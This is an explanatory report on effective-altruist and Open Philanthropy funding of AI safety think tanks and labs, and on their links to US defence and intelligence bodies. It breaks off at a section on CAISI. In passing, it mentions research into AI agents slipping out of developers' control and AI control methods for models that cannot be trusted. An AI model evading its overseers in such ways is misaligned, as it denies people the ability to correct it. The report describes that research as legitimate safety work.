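# Effective altruist and Open Philanthropy funding of AI safety organisations, and their ties to defence and intelligence agencies

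## Who funds AI safety work, and how do their grants operate?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Private philanthropy has paid for much of this work since the mid-2010s, and most of the large donors have some link to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Some of the research groups, think tanks and training programmes they fund also work for defence and intelligence agencies or place people in them. Critics say a small group of donors is buying influence over national policy, while the donors say they are paying for expertise that governments lack.

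### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to find where their money and time will help others most. It spread in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Its main causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI became a cause through the "longtermists", the part of the movement that believes protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. They argue that if a disaster could cut off or permanently damage the future, even a small reduction in its probability might be worth more than a certain but modest benefit today.

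In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, who runs the field's largest funder, making a version of this argument: the outcome seemed improbable but so large that it justified attention. The argument depends on how improbable the outcome is, which is a matter of judgement. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 their organisation saw at least a 10% chance that AI would bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by 2036. They also recall that few philanthropists worked on the problem then, which counted in its favour because the funder picks causes by their importance, their tractability and how little money they already attract.

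Organisations that receive grants from EA-linked donors do not necessarily share the philosophy. Berger told Smith that many of the funder's own staff come from outside the movement and that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point". The funder still pays for much of EA's infrastructure.

### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving was known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, but in practice its people still worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

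Coefficient Giving took its new name on 18 November 2025 alongside a plan to serve more donors, and it turned its internal programmes into funds that outside donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so roughly four-fifths came from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, its main client, are separate organisations with shared leaders. Tuna and Moskovitz hold two of the four seats on the board that governs the company employing the grantmakers, with Tuna as chair, and Berger holds a third (Coefficient Giving, *Our Structure*).

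Its spending on AI has grown very fast. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. "Fieldbuilding" means training, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
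| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 the funder committed $352 million to the AI work, about as much as in all of 2025. Very large grants account for part of the rise. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

The AI column excludes biosecurity, even though AI-assisted design of pathogens is one of the dangers the funder worries about most. It may also exclude grants for AI policy and governance, since Coefficient Giving names technical safety, security and fieldbuilding but does not say where its policy grants fall. This omission matters to readers interested in government, because think tank funding is mostly for policy work. Narrower figures also circulate for the technical AI safety team alone, which gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. These are less than half of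 the funder's whole AI budget.

These figures are also commitments, which can run for years. A $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts roughly half of that with the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The remainder, about $1 billion, is less than the AI and biosecurity figures combined, which may be because those figures include money to be paid in later years.

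Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that it and Good Ventures are "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy but gives no percentage. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies a field of some $450–750 million. Dividing $168 million by that range would not give a reliable estimate of the funder's share, because the two figures may not cover the same kinds of work.

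### The other donors

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the movement, traces much of the field's money to a handful of people. According to Fortune (2025), she names Moskovitz; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She puts their giving on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival, at more than $1 billion over the years. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit that much in a single year.

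Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of evaluators to rate applicants and combines their judgements into recommended grants. The fund gave about $35 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors and also runs its own funds. Its staff say it directed more than $60 million in 2025. Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to donate a share of what they earn when they sell their companies. The Long-Term Future Fund has for years made small grants to individuals and new projects. EA Funds, which runs it, is now replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund.

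The FTX Future Fund, the shortest-lived of these funders, launched in February 2022 with Bankman-Fried's money and quickly became one of the field's largest sources of grants. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and some recipients never got money they had counted on. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the fortunes of two remaining funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, both depend heavily on AI investments.

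Coefficient Giving wants more donors to fund AI safety. It argues that in policy work, the source of a group's money affects how others receive the group, so a right-of-centre organisation does better with recognisably right-of-centre funders. It adds that some conservative groups working on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". It therefore advises other donors, and by October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individuals on AI safety. It describes Longview as an independent adviser, though it provided some of Longview's early operating money. A recipient can therefore list more donors than the number who independently judged it worth funding.

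### How a grant moves

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages for a typical grant. Usually, a staff member called the grant investigator first identifies a promising group, has an initial conversation with it and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree that the idea deserves a closer look, the investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator wants to know what the work is, what might go wrong and what the group would do with more or less money.

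The investigator then writes a fuller case for a manager and the senior leadership, who generally decide within a week or two whether to give what the funder calls conditional approval. In 2026 it loosened the rules, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

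At this point no money has moved, and the organisation that approved the grant generally won't pay it. Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, sends a formal recommendation to a separate body. This may be its own public charity, Coefficient Giving Advisors, or the Good Ventures Foundation, or an outside institution such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. The group also includes the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a "social welfare organization", which US tax law allows to lobby more freely than a charity. The paying body does its own legal checks and may refuse, but the investigator and the approvers have in effect already made the decision. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the recipient asked for the cancellation or delay.

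In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. The funder does not ask for written reports by default, but the law requires them for some recipients, including individuals and projects that involve lobbying. The investigator commonly checks in every six months, and a renewal involves a new investigation.

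The last step is publishing the grant. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving says it will list the vast majority of its grants in a public database, typically within a few months. It makes rare exceptions where disclosure could endanger a recipient or undermine its work, particularly in sensitive political settings. Until mid-2025, most entries also included a short description of the recipient's work. Coefficient Giving has since stopped adding these descriptions, so outsiders can learn less from the newer records.

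### Whose name is on the payment

This arrangement produces what philanthropists call recommended grants, which one organisation selects and another legally pays. It confuses recipients enough that Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* explains who the unfamiliar payers are. It can also mislead researchers. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on US tax filings, credits the Good Ventures Foundation with $39.3 million in grants to RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation, in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's database lists gifts to RAND from the same period under its own name. Both very probably record much the same money, so adding them would count it twice.

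Stanford PACS's *The Philanthropy Toolkit* likens a donor-advised fund to an investment account for philanthropy. The donor contributes cash or shares, takes the tax deduction that year and can recommend grants at any time. The public charity that hosts the account legally owns the money, and filings list it, rather than the donor, as the payer.

Open Philanthropy's database entry *RAND Corporation* records a discretionary gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend as he chose. Matheny divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny and the general field but left the choice of projects to him, so the gift alone is weak evidence that it wanted any particular study. Coefficient Giving also uses "discretionary" for small grants that certain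 senior staff can recommend without the standard approval process.

Regranting means the first recipient passes the money on to others. In 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $150 million to the Gates Foundation and other grantmakers to regrant in fields they knew better. The final recipient's accounts would list the intermediary as the funder, so tracing the money to its origin takes a second set of records.

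### The defence and intelligence bodies

The government institutions that recur include the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's arm for speculative research. It was founded in 1958 and is best known for the computer network that grew into the internet. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does a similar job for the US intelligence agencies and sits under the Director of National Intelligence. Both mostly pay universities, companies and nonprofits to do research, and neither gathers intelligence itself. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

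A federally funded research and development centre is a research body that a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term agreement with a government agency. It does work that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot do as well. It may see government data that other contractors cannot, and in return it must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private firms for federal work. RAND operates several of these centres for the Pentagon, so it is a defence research organisation as well as a recipient of philanthropy.

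### Four kinds of tie

Ties between AI safety groups and these agencies can involve grants or gifts, contracts, staff movement or advice. The giver of a grant or gift receives no product or service in return, and grant databases and tax filings record the money. A contract obliges a group to deliver something to an agency for payment, such as a study, software or a set of tests, and appears in procurement records. Staff movement covers people who leave a funded group for an agency or the reverse, including those on temporary postings whose salary someone else pays. Berger welcomes such moves, and told Smith that regulators might later hire the experts whom philanthropy now supports. Advice includes testimony, briefings, written comments and seats on advisory boards. It is often unpaid, and officials can ignore it.

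A group can have a grant, a leader who has worked in government, or a plan to advise policymakers without having the other two, and none of these alone shows that a government decision changed. RAND had all three when Open Philanthropy made its first discretionary gift of $5.5 million to it. Before joining RAND, Matheny had worked at IARPA, at a Georgetown University think tank on security and technology, and in the White House. Open Philanthropy cited this record as a reason for its confidence, and part of the money was for research to inform policymakers. Only the records of particular decisions could show whether any official later acted differently.

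## Which national security think tanks does the money support?

Since 2017, Open Philanthropy has directed about $165 million to three American think tanks that advise defence and intelligence officials. About $102 million went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, $49 million to RAND and $14 million to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Open Philanthropy paid to create CSET. RAND was already old and large, and earned most of its income from federal agencies. CNAS has more than a hundred donors, including Open Philanthropy, arms manufacturers and the Pentagon. These differences affect how much Open Philanthropy could change at each think tank by giving more or by ending its funding.

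### CSET and its founding grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch CSET. The grant was large compared with its others at the time. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* attributes the size partly to the long commitment a new centre needs. CSET planned to track foreign progress in important technologies, starting with AI, to give officials practical options through papers and briefings, and to train people for policy jobs.

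Much of the case rested on the founding director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Earlier he had worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that promotes meat grown without animals. The funder believed he shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. It also asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about his standing, and they spoke on condition of anonymity. This is normal for references, but it means outsiders have only the funder's account of what they said.

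Several of the founding staff had also worked for defence or intelligence agencies. William Hannas came from the CIA's Senior Intelligence Service, where he was the main analyst of Chinese science and technology in the unit that studies openly available material. Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans and operations for cyber policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had managed programmes at IARPA and been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. Jamie Baker had served on the National Security Council and spent 15 years as a judge on the appeals court for the armed forces.

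Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, CSET's funder. She then spent time in Beijing studying Chinese AI before joining CSET. Careers like these give a think tank contacts and credibility with officials, but they do not show that the CIA or the Pentagon had any say in founding CSET.

### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy expected governments to act on AI more often as research advanced. A large funding decision or a new regulation could do great good or harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore decided to pay for better advice, without tying the grant to a particular policy.

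It also believed that people in national security and foreign policy were often too concerned with technological superiority over rivals. *Technology Roulette*, a report that former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig wrote for CNAS, makes the same argument. The report distinguishes superiority from security, because a country with the best technology can still have accidents with it. Superiority also doesn't protect against what Danzig calls emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that no single part has. His example is the First World War, which he thinks emerged from the way countries had adapted to new technology.

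Open Philanthropy applied this to AI. If two states each speed up their AI programmes because the other is doing so, each may cut testing to keep pace, and both may end up less safe, including the one that is ahead. A state might also strike first because it fears losing a weapon if it does not use it. Open Philanthropy feared that a "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could greatly increase these dangers, and hoped that officials who took accidents seriously could reduce them. It called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures in return for a few very large successes.

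The funder openly wanted to change how officials think. It is less clear whether a think tank can do this. The argument depends on trusted advisers shifting defence officials' priorities, but the advisers may instead adopt the officials' priorities.

CSET's recent work could support either view. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) describes a study of nearly 3,000 Chinese military contract awards, regular advice to American military leaders, and a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". It also held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, and published work on how AI causes harm. Much of this programme concerns competition with China, which a reader of the 2019 rationale would not have predicted, although the name of one event is poor evidence of a think tank's outlook. Perhaps the funder let CSET choose its own subjects, or perhaps CSET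 followed its audience's interests.

Open Philanthropy had already paid to promote the argument it used in its case for CSET. In August 2017 it recommended $260,000 to CNAS so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Toner investigated that grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*, the main reason for the grant was that the funder broadly agreed with Danzig's concerns. Danzig had drafted the manuscript before the grant, so the money brought views he already held to a wider audience. When Open Philanthropy cited *Technology Roulette* in its case for CSET, it disclosed in a footnote that it had funded outreach about the report.

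### What the funder thought could go wrong

Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about the CSET grant. It thought the risks and benefits of advanced AI were so poorly understood that useful advice might not yet be possible. It also worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI as a security matter, might prompt regulation and other heavy government involvement that "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". Open Philanthropy trusted CSET to be careful.

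The funder expected a new organisation to run into unforeseen problems, and it considered Matheny's leadership especially important. It said it would need to reconsider its support if he left. CSET staff reviewed the funder's text before publication, so it may leave out some doubts.

In January 2021, Open Philanthropy added $8 million, mainly for work on AI and security. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*, the entry for that grant, describes CSET as "incubated" by the first grant. Matheny left after a little over two years and joined the Biden administration in March. In August, with Murdick as CSET's director, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years.

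The three grants total $101.9 million. CSET announced the last increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's figure, and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. It described the money as a vote of confidence from its "main funder" in its work and its "policy outcomes". If CSET understood the renewal correctly, the funder was rewarding effects on policy, which gives a think tank a reason to seek and advertise such effects.

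### CSET's other donors and its claim to independence

CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors into bands, apparently by their total giving since the centre opened. Open Philanthropy is alone in the top band, which starts at $10 million, and gave about ten times that minimum. Six donors gave between $1 million and $10 million, including Google's philanthropic arm, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. Companies that sell to the military, such as Leidos and Scale AI, gave much less. The only government agency among the named donors is the National Science Foundation, which gave less than $200,000. There is no sign of defence contracts, so CSET's ties to the Pentagon seem to consist of people and advice.

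Open Philanthropy, CSET's founding funder, may now be less important to it. CSET's list of gifts for 2025 includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving. Its largest donors that year were Craig Falls and Google.org, which each gave at least $1 million. The other eleven donors gave less than $5 million between them, while Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025. CSET could still have been spending earlier grants in 2025, so the funder's absence from that year's list does not mean the money had run out. But CSET will have much less to spend unless other donors have increased their giving or Open Philanthropy has resumed its funding.

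Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, succeeding Murdick, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). All three leaders have come from the founding team, and Toner previously worked for CSET's main funder.

CSET maintains that its analysis is independent of "government, funder or ideological perspectives". It says its research agenda comes from its staff's ideas and from questions that policymakers and other leaders ask. It provides analysis but does not lobby or advocate policies. Employees must tell their managers about outside interests that overlap with their work, which CSET records in an internal register and reviews twice a year and at the start of new projects. It may then add a disclosure to a report or take someone off a project. These rules deal mainly with individual employees' interests and offer less protection against an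 interest the whole centre shares, such as keeping the goodwill of its main funder.

### Gifts to RAND's president

Matheny held three White House posts on technology and national security between March 2021 and June 2022, according to doc.surf's *Jason Gaverick Matheny*. He became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022, as RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023) confirms. Open Philanthropy made its first discretionary gift to RAND nine months later, and seven more are on record.

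| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; graduate school; China centre |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $3.4 million over two years | Forecasting platform |
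| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund; graduate school; China centre |
| After July 2022 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |

These gifts total $49.4 million, about $10 million more than the nine Good Ventures Foundation payments that Grantable found in tax filings for 2023 and 2024. The May 2025 gift accounts for $2.5 million of the difference, and the forecasting gift was spread over two years. Another organisation may have paid some of the rest, and the funder sometimes revises its published amounts.

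The latest gift in the table dates from May 2025. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, covers only the 2025 fiscal year, so it does not show how much the funder has given in 2026. It lists the National Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving" (the funder's new name) among donors who gave at least $100,000 in unrestricted funds. RAND does not give the amount, and the money may already be counted in the table.

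The repeated gifts make Matheny's discretion look narrower than it was on paper. He put money into the same training programme and research fund in April and October 2023, again in 2024, and again in 2025, so the funder could see how he had used one gift before deciding on the next. Its biosecurity team recommended the gift that Open Philanthropy says went to biosecurity, and its forecasting team recommended the one that went to a forecasting platform. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* gives the platform as the purpose of the money. Matheny and the funder had very probably discussed these uses in advance. The general-purpose gifts, which Luke Muehlhauser of the AI governance team recommended, may have left Matheny with more choice.

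Other donors in the same circle have supported RAND. In 2025, Jaan Tallinn gave about $1 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Tax filings show another $1 million from Founders Pledge, and Longview is among RAND's unrestricted donors for 2025.

A larger sum for this kind of research at RAND came from outside the group of effective altruist donors. The Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large proposals, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of RAND and the AI testing organisation METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, which would leave about $21 million for RAND. RAND's *Canary* describes the work as testing advanced AI for serious risks before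 its release.

### Where the rest of RAND's money comes from

RAND had revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year, after subtracting subcontracts and research it started itself. RAND's accounts use "Secretary of War", the current administration's name for the defence secretary.

| Source | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | $82.1 million | 17% |
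| Department of the Air Force | $55.7 million | 12% |
| Army | $47.1 million | 10% |
| Health and Human Services and related agencies | $72.6 million | 15% |
| Department of Homeland Security | $58.3 million | 12% |
| Contributions | $59.2 million | 13% |
| Foundations | $32.2 million | 7% |
| All other sources | $62.5 million | 13% |

The three defence lines at the top add up to $184.9 million, or 39% of the total. Contributions and foundations of every kind supplied $91.4 million, or 19%. That includes money for health, education and other subjects from donors with no connection to effective altruism, so Coefficient Giving's share must be well below 19%.

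RAND lists two intelligence agencies among its clients, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. It also lists DARPA, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the defence ministries of Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Denmark. It does not list the CIA or IARPA, Matheny's former agency. RAND does not say how much each client paid. The NSA's inclusion means that at least $100,000 of its projects were active that year, but the list does not show whether they concerned AI.

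Philanthropy may influence what RAND studies more than its share of RAND's revenue suggests. Government clients mostly pay for studies they have asked for, and RAND says it relies on philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for those clients. An extra million dollars that RAND's president can spend freely may therefore do more to start a new line of research than a million in Army contracts. A single programme can also depend heavily on one donor even if RAND as a whole does not. The $6 million that Open Philanthropy gave for the Technology and Security Policy Center is about 1% of RAND's annual revenue but could be a large part of that centre's budget.

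RAND states that its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias", whoever the sponsor is. This claim is much stronger than a promise to follow good procedures, and a list of funders cannot establish it. RAND's list does let readers check who paid, at least for funders above $100,000. In January 2026, RAND made Jim Mitre, a defence policy expert who had run its division for global and emerging risks, its chief research officer. His duties include setting research priorities and upholding standards for quality and independence, according to RAND (2026).

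### CNAS, with many donors

CNAS is a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. Open Philanthropy's early grants to it were small and mostly for specific projects. After the $260,000 grant for Danzig's outreach, Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $24,350 to plan possible work on AI governance and $116,744 for Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security. Another $250,000 paid for a report on lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic.

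Open Philanthropy recommended $101,187 for a working group on military AI. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates the recommendation to September 2021. The group was to bring together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* explains that they would look for confidence-building measures, which are steps that make states less likely to misjudge each other and drift into conflict. The grant was a direct attempt to address the emergent risks that Danzig had described.

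Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists a larger grant of $5,149,398 over three years from July 2022, an amount the funder updated in April 2024. According to Good Ventures, a second three-year grant of $8,324,325 followed, also for AI policy and governance. These two grants make up about 95% of the $14.2 million in Open Philanthropy grants to CNAS.

CNAS reports its donors in bands by amount given. The table draws on its list for October 2024 to September 2025. The first two rows are complete, and the others give examples.

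| Amount | Donors |
|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | Amazon; Coefficient Giving; Northrop Grumman; the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office |
| $250,000–499,999 | Carnegie Corporation; Embassy of Japan; Smith Richardson Foundation; DALHAP Investments (through RAND); the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| $100,000–249,999 | Anduril; DARPA; Founders Pledge; Google; Lockheed Martin; Meta; RTX |
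| $50,000–99,999 | BAE Systems; Boeing; Microsoft; Nvidia; Scale AI |

CNAS uses the funder's later name, although it was still called Open Philanthropy that year. The top band starts at $500,000 and has no upper limit, so donors in it may have given very different amounts. If Open Philanthropy paid its latest grant in equal yearly parts, it gave about $2.8 million that year, more than five times the minimum. Northrop Grumman, which builds bombers and missiles, may have given a similar amount or only $500,000.

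Many of these donors have a direct interest in what CNAS writes. Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Anduril sell weapons to the Pentagon, and Nvidia sells chips whose export the government restricts. The Pentagon's AI office pays for work at CNAS, which also advises on how the military should use AI. Any concern about Coefficient Giving's influence at CNAS therefore applies to these donors too. Their differing interests may protect CNAS somewhat, since a paper that pleases one donor could easily annoy another. They offer less protection on questions where the donors agree, such as whether AI deserves more attention from the defence establishment.

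CNAS says it keeps "strict intellectual independence and sole editorial direction and control" over its projects and publications. It takes no institutional positions, so each paper gives only its authors' views, and it does not lobby. It promises to name every donor each year, and its list includes people who gave less than $5,000. RAND lists only donors who gave at least $100,000. CSET's threshold is $2,500, but it keeps some donors anonymous.

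### How much each depends on the funder

By a rough calculation from CSET's donation bands, Open Philanthropy supplied at least about 60% of the centre's donations. If every other named donor had given the most its band allows, those donors would have supplied about $66 million altogether, compared with Open Philanthropy's $101.9 million. Open Philanthropy's true share was probably a good deal higher than 60%.

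The same method gives a maximum for CNAS. If all the other donors of $25,000 or more gave the minimum for their bands, they gave nearly $8 million in 2024–25. With $2.8 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be about a quarter at most, though it could be higher if Coefficient Giving paid most of its three-year grant in that year. The eight gifts to RAND would come to about $16 million a year if RAND received them evenly between 2023 and 2025, which is between 3% and 4% of its 2025 revenue.

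If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn in 2021, CSET would probably have had to shrink drastically or close. A withdrawal from CNAS today would hurt its AI programme but leave most of its defence work intact. For RAND, the loss would be small relative to its overall budget, but some of its newer work on AI and biosecurity might end. The possibility of withdrawal can influence staff even if nobody mentions it, because they can work out who pays them. But Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET after the director it had considered essential left, which suggests that it did not treat every disappointment as a reason to withdraw.

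Of the three think tanks, those that depend less on Open Philanthropy generally get more direct defence money. CSET, which depends on it most, lists no defence agency among its donors. RAND, which depends on it least, gets 39% of its revenue from the military and other national security agencies. With only three cases, this pattern may be a coincidence. Still, effective altruism isn't needed to explain the defence ties of RAND and CNAS. RAND was working for the Air Force decades before the movement existed, and the philanthropists chose it partly because officials already listened to it.

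The statements of independence mostly concern what researchers conclude, but a donor can also have a large effect by choosing which subjects they study. Open Philanthropy decided that Washington should have a think tank on AI and security, and that CNAS should do more on AI governance. Researchers at both may have reached their findings freely, on subjects that would have received less attention without this money. The grants can fairly be read as paying for that attention, but they do not show that the funder paid for particular conclusions.

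The three relationships also grew out of a small group of people who knew each other's work. Toner assessed the CNAS grant for Danzig's outreach, and Danzig's argument then supported the case for CSET, which Toner now leads. Danzig has given modest sums of his own to both CNAS and CSET. Matheny moved from CSET through the White House to RAND, and the funder's gifts to RAND began within a year of his arrival. Muehlhauser investigated CSET's founding grant and later recommended several of the gifts to RAND. Such overlaps are ordinary in a field where few people had studied both AI and national security by 2019. Because of them, an official who hears similar warnings from all three think tanks should not count the warnings as three separate opinions.

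## Do AI safety laboratories and testing bodies work with defence and intelligence agencies?

Technical AI safety groups run experiments on AI models to measure what they can do, look for dangerous behaviour and develop ways to control it. Six of the main groups that effective altruist donors have supported are METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI. Their funding lists and grant records show no payment from a defence or intelligence agency, whereas RAND and CNAS take money from the Pentagon. But some of the technical groups work with civilian government bodies, two of which have military and intelligence partners.

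### What the six groups disclose

METR lists no defence or intelligence agency as a donor, client or partner. It studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. It names more than a dozen donors, including Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on advanced models. METR also belongs to a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, and to California's cybersecurity task force.

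Coefficient Giving is also missing from METR's list, but METR says it has many donors it does not name. The funder has an older link to METR through the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists two grants to the centre, of $265,000 and $1.25 million. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) describes the larger as general support over two years, so it does not show how much went to the team that became METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was later an unpaid adviser to METR, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*.

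Some critics see METR's work with RAND as a government tie. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from a group that campaigns against online censorship, correctly points out that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government. But philanthropists paid for Canary, METR and RAND's joint project. METR describes RAND's part as parallel work that mainly concerns misuse, while METR tests whether models can act autonomously. The project does not make METR a defence contractor, though it could bring METR's methods to RAND's government clients, and METR planned to help governments run such tests.

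Epoch AI gives the most detail about its funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, roughly 95% of the value of all donations with a stated amount. The latest entry, for $22.7 million, is very probably the first yearly instalment of the $68 million that Coefficient Giving promised over three years, because it is almost exactly a third of that sum.

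Epoch AI lists its government clients as the British technology department, the European AI Office and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder. It names no defence or intelligence body. But it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, and it sometimes keeps its advice to governments private when the subject is sensitive, so a small job for a defence agency could be missing.

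FAR.AI's research includes how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI* (2022) records a $625,000 grant in December 2022 and a later one of $2.4 million for research expenses. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main supporters included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET. CSET received most of its own donations from Open Philanthropy, so some of its contribution may have been Open Philanthropy money.

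FAR.AI planned to use this money for a new team that would work with government safety institutes in Britain, the United States and the EU on ways to check AI companies' safety claims. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a further $500,000 in philanthropic funding for FAR.AI to build tests of AI manipulation for a regulator, the European AI Office. Founders Pledge argues that the government testing bodies are too small to do their basic work without outside experts. Neither FAR.AI nor Founders Pledge mentions a defence or intelligence client.

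Less evidence is available for the remaining three groups:

- Apollo Research develops tests of whether AI models are safe and do what people intend. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records $1.54 million to start the organisation, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* adds $2.18 million for general support.
- The Center for AI Safety does technical research and helps build the field. It received $5.16 million in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022).
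- Redwood Research is known for its work on AI control, which tries to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model cannot be trusted. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for it over two years.

The grant records for these three contain no mention of defence or intelligence work. The records are weaker evidence than Epoch AI's client list, because a funder has little reason to describe a grantee's other clients. The Redwood grant does show the funder actively shaping the field. Coefficient Giving says its staff encouraged Redwood and Epoch AI to come back with bigger plans.

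### CAISI, the Pentagon and the NSA

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US government. It is part of NIST, which belongs to the civilian Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

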